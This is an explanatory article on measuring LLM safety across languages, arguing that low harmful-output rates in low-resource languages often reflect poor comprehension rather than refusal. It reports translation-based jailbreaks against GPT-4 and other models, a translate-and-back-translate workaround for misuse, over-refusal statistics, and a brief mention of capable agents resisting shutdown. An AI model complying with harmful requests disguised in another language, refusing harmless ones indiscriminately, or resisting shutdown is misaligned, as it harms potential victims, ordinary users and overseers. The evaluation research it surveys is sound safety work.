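# Do Lower Harmful-Output Rates in Low-Resource Languages Show Equal AI Safety?

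## How language models are made safe and how their safety is counted across languages

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them in many languages. Developers train the models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and other harms. Researchers test this training by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many of its answers contain harmful help.

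Many studies find more harmful answers in languages with little digital text than in English, but for some models and languages the count is lower. A lower count does not by itself show that speakers of those languages are at least as safe as English speakers, because a model that cannot understand a question will also do well on such a test. Understanding why requires knowing how a model learns a language and what exactly the tests count.

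### Training text and low-resource languages

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns language by adjusting its internal settings to better predict each next word in a large body of text. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), this text usually contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most of it comes from web pages. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) describes widely used collections, including a Wikipedia release with about 4.3 billion tokens and a filtered collection of web pages with about 600 billion.

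Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion pages. English accounts for 42% of those pages, but only 18% of the world's people speak it, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to send in addresses of websites they know.

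Developers who build on this archive often increase the share of English further. Takase and Honda (2026) point out in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that English documents made up about 90% of the pretraining text of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. Few developers publish this figure, as Meta did, so Takase and Honda estimated the language mix for other models. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences without a prompt and identified the language of each sequence. For Llama 2, the estimate ranked languages much as the published figures do (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). By the same estimate, the training text of the other open models they compared also had a much larger share of English than Common Crawl does. This evidence is indirect, but for most models there is nothing better. One exception is the open model *Apertus* (2025),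 whose developers published a breakdown by language of FineWeb-2, a large web collection.

The imbalance shows up in what models can do. Takase and Honda also gave models the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 87.2% of them in English, 58.0% in Telugu and 56.8% in Swahili. Its successor, Qwen3-32B, scored higher in every language but still fell from 95.6% in English to 74.4% in Swahili. The mathematics is the same in every language, so the lower scores come from how the models read and write those languages.

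A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models, however many people speak it. Researchers class Quechua as low-resource, for example, even though millions of people speak it. They do not agree on a more precise definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyzed 150 papers that use the term and found definitions that drew on data and software tools, the number of speakers and experts, political and economic history, and how much say a community has in the technology built for it.

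Developers rarely disclose how much text in each language a model was trained on, so safety researchers mostly use a language's share of a public web collection as a proxy. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a language high-resource if it has more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, use how much text each language has in another web collection, mC4. They caution that this describes what is on the web rather than what models were trained on, since nobody outside the companies knows the training data for each language.

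Different proxies put the same language in different groups. Bengali is medium-resource by Common Crawl share in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), but it is one of three low-resource languages in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests that Deng and colleagues published in 2024. Later work such as *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reuses the MultiJail grouping. Hindi is medium-resource for Aziz and colleagues but high-resource in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), which follows a taxonomy based on both raw and labelled data. That taxonomy classes about 94% of the world's languages, with around 1.2 billion speakers, as low-resource. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages it includes.

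The proxies are also crude. Common Crawl identifies the language of a page with software that recognizes 160 languages, so thousands of others have no measured share. The share of pages also doesn't measure the quality of the text. *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that for many low-resource languages the automatic label on web text is wrong around 95% of the time, and that the available text comes from few sources, with the Bible heavily over-represented. A model may therefore have quite different abilities in two languages with equal shares.

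### Safety training and the languages it covers

Pretraining doesn't teach a model to refuse requests, so it will continue a dangerous text as readily as a recipe. Developers change this in a second stage of training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In other methods, raters mark the better of two answers to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict those ratings and uses its scores to reward or penalise the first. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the second model.

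All of this needs data, which is usually in English. Lemofouet and colleagues write that most of the methods were designed for English and depend on large sets of labelled examples that do not exist for most of the world's languages. Each added language also requires more data. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), an English-only training set has 2,889 samples, and giving twelve languages the same number each takes 34,668.

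Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, explain why such data remain scarce. Recruiting native speakers willing to write and label harmful material is slow and expensive. Machine translation is cheap, but it reproduces English examples and misses what is dangerous or insulting locally. A well-trained model may also refuse to translate a harmful request. Developers therefore have to hope that refusals learned in English will carry over to other languages, but Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that they do not do so reliably.

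Safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. It counted 6 safety papers on English alone and 1 that covered any other language in 2020, compared with 118 and 35 in 2024. The gap widened from 5 papers to 83, although the share of work that looked beyond English was about the same in 2024 as the year before, a little under a quarter. Chinese came second to English, with roughly a tenth of the attention. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The exact counts are rough because the survey leaves out the big machine-learning conferences and finds papers by the words "safe" and "safety" in their abstracts, but the choice of keywords is unlikely to explain an imbalance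 this large.

The same survey found that safety test data also centre on English. Yong and colleagues cite an earlier review in which every public safety test set contains English and only two include a second language, Chinese in both cases. The survey also examined 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one. Yong and colleagues add that this multilingual testing mostly covers languages in which the developers had already fine-tuned the model. Testers therefore tend to skip the languages where they would be most likely to find a problem.

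All this training aims to produce refusals, answers that identify a request as harmful and either decline it or offer a safe alternative. In a commercial chatbot, a refusal may also come from a filter outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's own refusals from those of a filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model and a filter that removes the answer before it reaches the user. On one set of 97 harmful requests, the provider's filter stopped 18.6% of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A published refusal rate can combine all three kinds of refusal, and a filter may not work equally well in every language.

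### From a list of requests to a percentage

Nawal and colleagues ran a fairly typical test. They began with 296 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection that covers many kinds of misuse. "Harmful" is meant broadly here, since 80 of the 296 are requests for copyrighted text. A language model translated the requests from English into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and two other models checked whether each translation was still the same request. The researchers then gave every version to ten models and collected the answers.

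A judge, which can be a person or a model, then labels each answer as harmful or not. Here the judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which scored each answer on a five-point scale. A score of three or more counted as harmful. If the judge gives such a score to 74 of 296 answers in some language, the harmful-output rate for that language is 25%.

Automated judges make mistakes, and researchers are least often able to check them in the languages that matter most for the comparison. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, native-speaking graduate students scored 400 answers each in English, Chinese and Hindi and agreed with GPT-4o on 85%, 81% and 78% of them. The researchers had no native speakers for the other four languages, so they relied on other models and machine translation.

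The harmful-output rate depends on the denominator as well as the judge. In this test, a model could first fetch a web page, and the rate covers only the answers it gave after doing so. Other researchers divide by all requests, or by all answers that were not refusals. For the English answers of one open model, Aya 101, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 60% and a harmful share of 63% among answers that were not refusals. The two figures are close because Aya 101 refused so few requests, and they would be far apart for a model that refused most of them.

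Studies also report the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Measuring over-refusal helps identify models that look safe only because they are unhelpful. Neuwinger and colleagues measure it with matched pairs, keeping the wording of a harmful request but replacing the dangerous terms with innocent ones. Native or fluent speakers who reviewed the pairs agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the counted over-refusals may have been reasonable. The over-refusal rate also depends on the test set. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, the same group of models refused at most 2.8% of the requests in an older harmless set and between 15.2% and 45.2% in a newer and harder one.

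Aziz and colleagues define refusal selectivity as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones has a selectivity of 90 − 5 = 85 points. A second model that also refuses 90 of the harmful requests, but refuses 80 of the harmless ones, has a selectivity of only 10 points. The two models are equally safe if judged only by their refusal rate on harmful requests, but the second barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

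In tests of three open models, Aziz and colleagues found that the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models also refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so their selectivity, the difference between the two refusal rates, was about 34 points. Low-resource languages did worse on this measure, the reverse of the pattern in which they look safer. The judge labelled only refusals, so the test does not show how many of the remaining 56% of answers to harmful requests gave dangerous instructions and how many were useless, confused text.

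The harmful-output rate has a similar gap, because it does not distinguish between the reasons a response is harmless. Given a request in Igbo for help with a weapon, one model might decline because the request is dangerous. Another might mistake it for a question about farming and answer that, a third might apologise that it does not speak Igbo well, and a fourth might return broken sentences. In the test by Nawal and colleagues, the judge would mark all four responses "non-harmful", as it would any response without harmful help in it, including a blank one.

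*TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, labels off-target or incoherent answers separately. Models gave more of these answers in African languages than in English, even when the requests were harmless. When the requests are harmful, such answers can be mistaken for caution. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that most models refused less often in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, 1%, but it had almost completely failed to understand the prompts. A low harmful-output rate in a low-resource language therefore doesn't show how many of the answers were refusals.

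## Two reasons for a low harmful-output rate: refusal and limited ability

Refusal and limited ability can produce the same low harmful-output rate. If the model becomes more capable, the rate can rise where limited ability had kept it low, but it will stay low where the model continues to refuse harmful requests.

### A formula and two languages

Suppose that a model gives harmful help only when it understands a request, does not refuse it, and then manages to write a usable answer. Let *u* be the share of harmful requests that the model understands, *r* the share of those understood requests that it refuses, and *g* the share of the rest that get a usable harmful answer. With all harmful requests in the denominator, the harmful-output rate *H* is

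*H* = *u*(1 − *r*)*g*

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages. In language A, it understands all 100 (*u* = 1), refuses 90 (*r* = 0.9) and gives usable harmful help with the other 10 (*g* = 1). *H* is therefore 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 10%.

In language B, the model understands only 40 of the 100 requests (*u* = 0.4) and refuses half of those (*r* = 0.5). It tries to help with the other 20 and produces something usable for 10 of them (*g* = 0.5), so *H* is again 10% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). Another 70 are failed answers, because the model misunderstood 60 requests and 10 of its attempts at harmful help were useless.

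Suppose the developer then trains the model on much more text in language B, until it reads and writes B as well as A, but does nothing about refusals. Both *u* and *g* rise to 1 while *r* stays at 0.5, so *H* rises to 50%.

| Per 100 harmful requests | Refusals | Harmful answers | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Language B | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Language B after the model learns it fully | 50 | 50 | 0 |

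The model has a low harmful-output rate in language A because it understands harmful requests and refuses them, which is robustness from alignment. Its low rate in language B is mostly robustness from limited capability, because it misunderstands most requests and often cannot produce a usable answer to the others.

Finding *r* requires knowing *ug* as well as *H*, because *r* = 1 − *H*/(*ug*). If *H* is 10%, then *r* is 0.9 when the model has full command of the language (*ug* = 1), 0.5 when *ug* is 0.2, and zero when *ug* is 0.1. A harmful-output rate of 10% could therefore come from a model that refuses 90% of the requests it understands or from one that refuses none of them.

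If the formula were exactly right, two further measurements would show how much refusal and limited ability each contribute to a low harmful-output rate. A tester could count refusals separately and estimate *u* with a comprehension probe, a separate test of whether the model can state what a request asks for. In language B, the model refuses 20% of all requests and understands 40%, so *r*, the share of understood requests that it refuses, is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

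Real models can behave much like this example. In *TukaBench*, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to 39.9% of harmful requests in English and 38.1% on average in six African languages, but it refused 56.3% in English and only 17.8% in the African languages.

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) deals with the problem by reporting two figures for each language. It sorts answers into harmful answers, refusals, and irrelevant answers, which are nonsensical or miss the point of the request. The harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that are harmful, and the "following rate" is the share of all answers that are relevant. On these measures, language A would have a harmful rate of 10% and a following rate of 100%, while language B would have a harmful rate of 33% (10/30) and a following rate of 30%, so the two would no longer look alike. The 33% is still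 below the 50% that the model would reach with full command of the language, because the harmful rate also excludes the 10 useless attempts at harmful help.

Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had higher harmful rates in low-resource languages, for example 32% in Hausa against 0% in Chinese. Its following rate, the share of answers that were relevant, was 76% in Hausa and 100% in Chinese. If they had counted the irrelevant Hausa answers as safe, the Hausa harmful rate would have been about 24% (0.32 × 0.76). Counting failed answers as safe can therefore make a language look safer than it is, even when it still looks less safe than the others.

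### What the formula leaves out

A model can refuse a request without understanding it. It might react to a single alarming word, or decline everything in a language it handles badly, which is called language deflection. Such refusals don't change *H*, since the formula assumes that misunderstood requests lead to no harm, but they inflate the count of refusals. If the model in language B also refused half of the 60 requests it misunderstood, a tester would count 50 refusals instead of 20. Dividing 50 by the 40 understood requests would give an impossible *r* of 125%.

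Several models in *TukaBench* refused nearly half of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, in English as well as in African languages. This suggests that they reacted more to the wording than to the meaning. Measuring over-refusal helps detect this problem.

A model can also give a harmful answer to a request it has misunderstood. The formula therefore needs an extra term, (1 − *u*)*m*, where *m* is the share of misunderstood requests that still get a harmful answer. If *m* were 0.1 in language B, this term would add 6 points to *H*.

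In one test, *m* was far from negligible. Nawal and colleagues asked models to state the aim of each harmful request in English, then compared these statements with the models' earlier answers to the same requests. They excluded requests for copyrighted text. In four lower-resource languages, the smaller open models gave harmful answers to 71.0% of the requests they had understood and 53.7% of those they had not. Both figures cover only answers given after the models fetched a web page.

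The page is a likely reason for the second figure, because it was in English and already contained the harmful help. A model could repeat parts of it without understanding the question. The probe was also a separate task, so a model might fail to summarise a request in English but still understand enough of it to answer. *u* doesn't capture this partial understanding because it treats understanding as all or nothing.

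### An older distinction between two kinds of robustness

The idea that robustness has two sources comes from work on trained agents in general. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed measuring robustness along two axes, capability and alignment. An agent in a situation that its training did not cover may break down, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Mikulik thought the second failure more dangerous because a capable agent might resist being shut down.

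Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey later demonstrated the second kind of failure in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents, which learned by trial and reward, kept their skills in new surroundings but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

A model trained mostly in English may or may not keep its ability in a low-resource language, and the same is true of its refusals. If only the ability carries over, harmful answers become more common. If neither does, the model seldom refuses but still gives few harmful answers, because it lacks the ability to give them. According to *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), small models that do not officially support Swahili had low rates of harmful answers in it, probably because they could not write coherent Swahili text.

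*2-D Robustness* notes that there was no obvious way to measure its two axes. Measuring them is easier in tests across languages, because a tester can send the same request in English and in Igbo and check separately whether the model understood each version.

### Why the cause of a low rate matters

Protection that comes from inability weakens as the model improves. In the example, keeping *H* at 10% while *ug* rises from 0.2 to 1 requires *r* to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. When *ug* is 0.5, the model already has to refuse 80% of the requests it understands. Developers want their models to get better at more languages, so refusals have to improve at the same time.

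*TukaBench* tested older and newer models from the same companies, which allows a rough check on whether refusals improve along with comprehension. The results are mostly encouraging. GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o in every African language tested, and also fewer off-target or incoherent ones, so its comprehension and refusals evidently both improved.

xAI's Grok models show what happens otherwise, in one language. On 343 harmful requests about African settings, put to the models in Amharic, the share of failed answers fell from 50.2% for Grok-3 to 27.4% for Grok-4.3. The harmful share rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. If the failed answers are set aside, the older model refused about 74% of the remaining requests and the newer one about 75%. In other words, *r* hardly moved while the model engaged with many more requests, and the number of harmful answers grew roughly as the formula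 would predict. The rise amounts to only about 18 answers, however, and the automated judge agreed with native speakers on just 57% of a sample of Amharic answers, so this is an illustration and not much more.

Making requests easier to understand doesn't always increase harm. When the same researchers mixed English into the African-language requests, as bilingual speakers often do, models gave fewer off-target answers. The average harmful share also fell in all six models tested, by between 0.9 and 7.9 points. The English words may have helped the models apply refusals they had learned in English, so that *r* rose along with *u*. The jump to 50% in language B assumes that *r* stays the same, which would need to be tested for each model.

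The limited ability that prevents harmful answers also makes a model less useful to people with ordinary questions. Suppose the model in the example is as capable with harmless requests as with harmful ones in each language, and never refuses the harmless ones. Speakers of language A would always get a usable answer, while speakers of language B would get one 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), even though the harmful-output rate is the same for both. In *TukaBench*, DeepSeek-3.2 answered 41% of the harmless requests in English but 19% in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. The English figure is low because the model refused many of these requests, which were designed to look alarming.

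Speakers of some languages may get both more harmful output and less useful help. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, which draws on a review of 207 studies, calls current systems "simultaneously more dangerous and less useful" for speakers of low-resource languages. Its leading figures, a rise in harmful content from 1% to 35% and a 20-point drop in instruction-following, match those Shen and colleagues gave for GPT-4, so they should not be taken as a description of newer models or a second confirmation of the same result.

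A low harmful-output rate can also lead a developer to think a language needs no further attention. In a sample of *TukaBench* answers, native speakers labelled fewer as harmful in Igbo and Amharic than in Swahili, even though the models refused more than twice as often in Swahili. A developer who looked only at harmful answers would prioritize Swahili over the other two for more safety training. Few developers describe safety tests in more than one language, so there may be no other published figure to correct this impression.

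### Does it matter why an answer is harmless?

One can object that preventing harm matters more than why the model failed to cause it. If a model gives two harmful answers in Igbo for every ten in English, fewer people get help with a crime in Igbo, and a potential victim has no reason to care whether the model refused or was confused. Mikulik made a similar point about agents in general: for some systems, being totally confused in a new situation may be preferable to competently pursuing the wrong goal. The objection seems right when applied to one model at one time. It would be a mistake to improve a model's Igbo without first checking that it will refuse dangerous requests in Igbo.

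But the objection holds only if people who want harmful help have no other way to ask. Someone planning a fraud can translate the request into English and the answer back into Igbo. The model's poor Igbo then delays that person by a few minutes, and the only protection left is that the model may refuse in English. People with ordinary questions can use the same workaround, but they have to do it every time.

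Failed answers can also do harm that *H* doesn't record. A refusal may include a safe alternative, such as a crisis line number for a person who asks about suicide, but a model that misunderstands the question won't offer this help.

### Can refusal be separated from ability?

Another objection is that the distinction between refusal and limited ability is itself confused. A model must understand a request to refuse it as harmful, so refusal is partly a matter of ability. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* raised the same worry, that a sufficiently dumb model cannot know what people want from it. An observer can also describe any incompetent behaviour as the competent pursuit of some strange goal. On this view, there is no principled way to say which failures come from an agent's abilities and which from its aims.

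A commenter under the post also sensibly replies that, although behaviour alone may not settle the question, people usually have more to go on. They can often tell when someone fails from incompetence rather than ill will. Researchers can experiment on a model, for example by fine-tuning it or rewording its instructions to see whether a missing ability appears. A robot whose planning software is too weak to find a good route lacks ability by any ordinary standard, even if one could invent a goal that fits its movements.

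The formula already accounts for part of the objection. Because *r* covers only the requests the model understands, a misunderstood request never counts as a failure to refuse.

Research on models' internal activity also suggests that a model can have some understanding of a request's harm and still not refuse it. Aziz and colleagues examined three open models across 23 languages and could use this activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones even in low-resource languages, where the models often failed to refuse. The signal was often weaker in those languages, though, which suggests that understanding and refusal are connected.

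A practical version of the objection is harder to answer. Shen and colleagues found that safety training on translated examples reduced harmful answers much less in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and they attribute this to the shortage of pretraining text. If they are right, a developer may be unable to raise *r* very far in a language without first raising *u*, even though the two are still different quantities to measure.

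### How much protection do unusable answers give?

An answer too garbled to follow is less dangerous than clear instructions, which is why the formula includes *g*. But this protection is weaker than it appears in a single test, because people can ask again. Suppose that in language B, each attempt at a request that the model understands and doesn't refuse has an independent 50% chance of producing a usable answer. After three attempts the chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the share of harmful requests that eventually succeed rises from 10% to 17.5%. In language A it stays at 10%, provided the model refuses the same requests each time. Real refusals also vary between attempts, so the actual difference may be smaller.

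Judges may also disagree about what is usable. A judge that reads a machine translation of an answer may see nonsense where a native speaker would see rough but workable instructions. Nawal and colleagues ran a second automated check on answers that their judge had labelled non-harmful, and in every group of models it classed some of them as partly or fully harmful. Some answers that lower *H* in a low-resource language may therefore be more useful to a wrongdoer than their label implies.

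### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers of advanced AI already argue that systems are safe because they are unable to do serious harm, and some researchers have set out what such an argument must establish. Several British industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) divide the arguments for AI into four types: inability (the system cannot cause a catastrophe), control (control measures would stop it), trustworthiness (it reliably behaves well even though it could do harm) and deference (credible AI advisers have judged it safe).

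A low harmful-output rate in language B could at most support a weak argument from inability. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to list the ways people could use a system to cause a catastrophe, then design safe "proxy tasks" that the system would have to be able to do for those plans to work. The developers must then show that the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and that this fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there. They must also show that the system won't acquire the ability while it is in use, and that the testers are about as inventive as the people who might misuse it. Because testers will always miss something, Clymer and colleagues recommend that the system also fail much easier versions of the tasks, as a margin of safety.

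A typical multilingual safety test does little to show that a model is unable to produce harmful answers. The testers send each request in a fixed form, without first training the model to answer in the language. They don't measure how close the failed answers came to being usable, or say how long the result should hold. Clymer and colleagues also expect developers to consider other software that users may combine with a model, such as a translation tool. A model that fails in a low-resource language may have all the dangerous knowledge it needs and lack only skill in that language. If it can write the harmful answer in English, a user can translate the answer, and the argument that limited ability makes the model safe fails.

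A high refusal rate in language A supports an argument from trustworthiness, because the model could have helped but declined. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a system may behave well in tests and badly in use, either because conditions differ or because a rare input triggers behaviour that no test sampled. Ninety refusals out of 100 therefore show only how the model responded to those 100 requests under test conditions.

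They rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but say they scale poorly to more capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of those abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones will need other arguments. This change may come sooner in a low-resource language, since the model only needs to learn to express in that language what it can already do in English.

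Clymer and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, while most requests in multilingual tests involve lesser harms. Also, a chatbot that cannot help design a biological weapon is still useful to nearly everyone, but one that cannot follow Igbo is of little use to people who speak only Igbo.

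## Harmful-output rates on translated requests

Most comparisons between languages translate the same English requests into each language and count a model's harmful answers. The first well-known tests, in 2023 and 2024, found far more harmful answers in low-resource languages than in English. Later tests found the same for many models, but for others the languages hardly differed, and in a few cases English had the most harmful answers.

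### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reports the best-known result, a jump in harmful answers from 0.96% of requests in English to 79% after translation. The researchers used Google Translate to put the 520 requests of AdvBench, a public English collection, into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand as harmful, refusals or unclear.

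The 79% is the share of requests for which GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of four low-resource languages, so each request had four chances to succeed where the English version had one. The share of harmful answers was 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of 35%. Pooling four high-resource languages in the same way gives 11%. The gap is still large when the number of attempts is equal, at 35% against 1% in English for one attempt and 79% against 11% for four.

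Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine other languages to create the MultiJail set. They machine-translated the models' answers into English, and GPT-4 labelled each one safe, unsafe or invalid. For ChatGPT, 0.6% of all answers were harmful in English, 4.3% on average in three other high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and 14.9% in three low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%. People often quote this result as "three times" the harmful content, which is right when the comparison is with the other high-resource languages. Compared with English, the low-resource rate was more than ten times as high for GPT-4 and more than twenty times as high for ChatGPT.

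Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4. In Bengali, 13.3% of all answers were harmful in the first study and 12.7% in the second. In Arabic, the figures were 3.7% and 3.5%. Thai differed more, at 10.4% and 5.1%. Because the studies used different requests, translators and judges, this much agreement makes it unlikely that the gap was an accident of one test.

The averages combine languages with very different rates. ChatGPT's low-resource average is 14.9%, but its rate was 28.3% in Bengali, 8.6% in Javanese and 7.9% in Swahili. Without Bengali, the average would be 8.3%, barely above the 7.9% for Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues class as high-resource, and well below the 18.1% for Thai. The rates also depend on which requests are tested. In a pilot with only 15 requests, all chosen because they were hard to refuse reliably, the average harmful share was about 11% in high-resource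 languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

Shen and colleagues machine-translated AdvBench requests and also found higher harmful-output rates in low-resource languages. At most 2% of GPT-4's relevant answers were harmful in any of nine high-resource languages, while the share in nine low-resource languages ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. Their introduction gives 35% for low-resource languages and a following rate of 80%, but the figures for the individual languages average 30% and 74%. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* repeats the 35%. It also gives the 1% rate for high-resource languages as the English rate, although English was not among the nine high-resource languages in the GPT-4 test.

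### Open models with lower rates in low-resource languages

Deng and colleagues also sent MultiJail to three open models, where harmful-output rates varied less consistently with language resource level. Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational version of Llama 2, gave harmful answers to 2.2% of requests in the three high-resource languages (21 of 945) and 1.7% in the three low-resource languages (16 of 945). The rate in English was 0.6%. Invalid answers rose from 5.7% in the high-resource group to 33.1% in the low-resource group, and Deng and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the low harmful rate comes from safe answers or just from more invalid ones.

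Vicuna is easier to interpret because it had no specific safety training. Of all its answers, 57% were harmful in English and 29% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Refusals don't explain the drop, because the share of safe answers also fell, from 38% to 9%. Invalid answers rose from 5% to 62%, so Vicuna's lower harmful-output rate reflects its limited capability in these languages. A developer who saw only the harmful-output rates would conclude that a model with hardly any safeguards was twice as safe in these languages as in English.

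Developers deliberately included Javanese, a low-resource language, in both the pretraining and fine-tuning of the third model, SeaLLM-v2. In Javanese, 6% of its answers were harmful, 12% were invalid and 82% were safe. In Swahili, which they had not targeted, 30% were harmful and 64% were invalid. A low harmful-output rate in a low-resource language can therefore come with mostly safe answers, but checking this requires the invalid and safe rates too.

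### Tests of newer models

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, compared six models in ten languages, which makes it easier to see how much the direction of the difference between languages depends on the model. They used 200 HarmBench requests without any added attack. GPT-4o judged the answers in the original language, and native speakers checked samples in every language but Swahili. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer in five of the languages.

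| Model | English | German | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 17.0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 13.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

Each of the four open models gave more harmful answers in all three low-resource languages than in English, usually by a wide margin. Llama-3.1-8B gave 12 harmful answers in English and 108 in Bengali. GPT-4o's results differed little between languages. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 12 harmful answers in English and only 3 in Bengali, so this model looks four times as safe in Bengali.

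That last difference, nine answers in 200, is unlikely to be chance when taken alone, but six models and nine languages give 54 comparisons with English, and one or two gaps of this size could turn up by luck. On AdvBench, which Atil and colleagues also used, Sonnet 4 instead gave more harmful answers in Bengali (4 of 520) than in English (2 of 520). On HarmBench, however, Sonnet 4 had a lower rate in eight of the nine other languages than in English, and the same rate in Swahili.

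Sonnet 4 gave 5 harmful answers in German, fewer than in English, even though it can read and write German. Something other than weak language skills must therefore explain the lower rate. The same factor may lower the Bengali rate, or more of the Bengali answers may be language failures. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

Qwen's results in Swahili look more like a case of limited ability. Qwen2.5-14B had a much lower harmful-output rate than the 7B model in English (2.0% against 11.5% of all requests) but more than twice the rate in Swahili (39.5% against 17.0%). Its Swahili rate was also higher on AdvBench. This would be expected if the 7B model often failed to produce usable Swahili, while the 14B model could write Swahili but had not learned to refuse harmful requests in it. But the 14B model did better than the 7B model in Bengali and Telugu, and this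 explanation remains a guess without counts of failed answers.

The ranking of the languages changed under adversarial prompts, and English was no longer reliably among the safest. Deng and colleagues had similarly found that a deliberate attack raised the rate of harmful answers in every language group and left little difference between the groups.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 45,000 items in twelve languages, gives another example of results that depend on the test. Its score combines the rate of unsafe responses with results from a multiple-choice test of whether the model can identify unsafe requests, so it is not a harmful-output rate. Lower scores are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English and did better in Arabic (7.0) and Thai (5.9), but worse in the two low-resource languages, Bengali (24.0) and Malay (26.6). It also refused many harmless requests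 in Arabic and Thai, so its better scores there may partly reflect indiscriminate caution. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly better in Bengali (23.4) than in English (27.6), but in the HarmBench test it gave almost four times as many harmful answers in Bengali as in English.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 MultiJail requests to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Every model had its lowest harmful-output rate in English. Rates in the other languages were also low, and only DeepSeek-V3's exceeded 10% of answers, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

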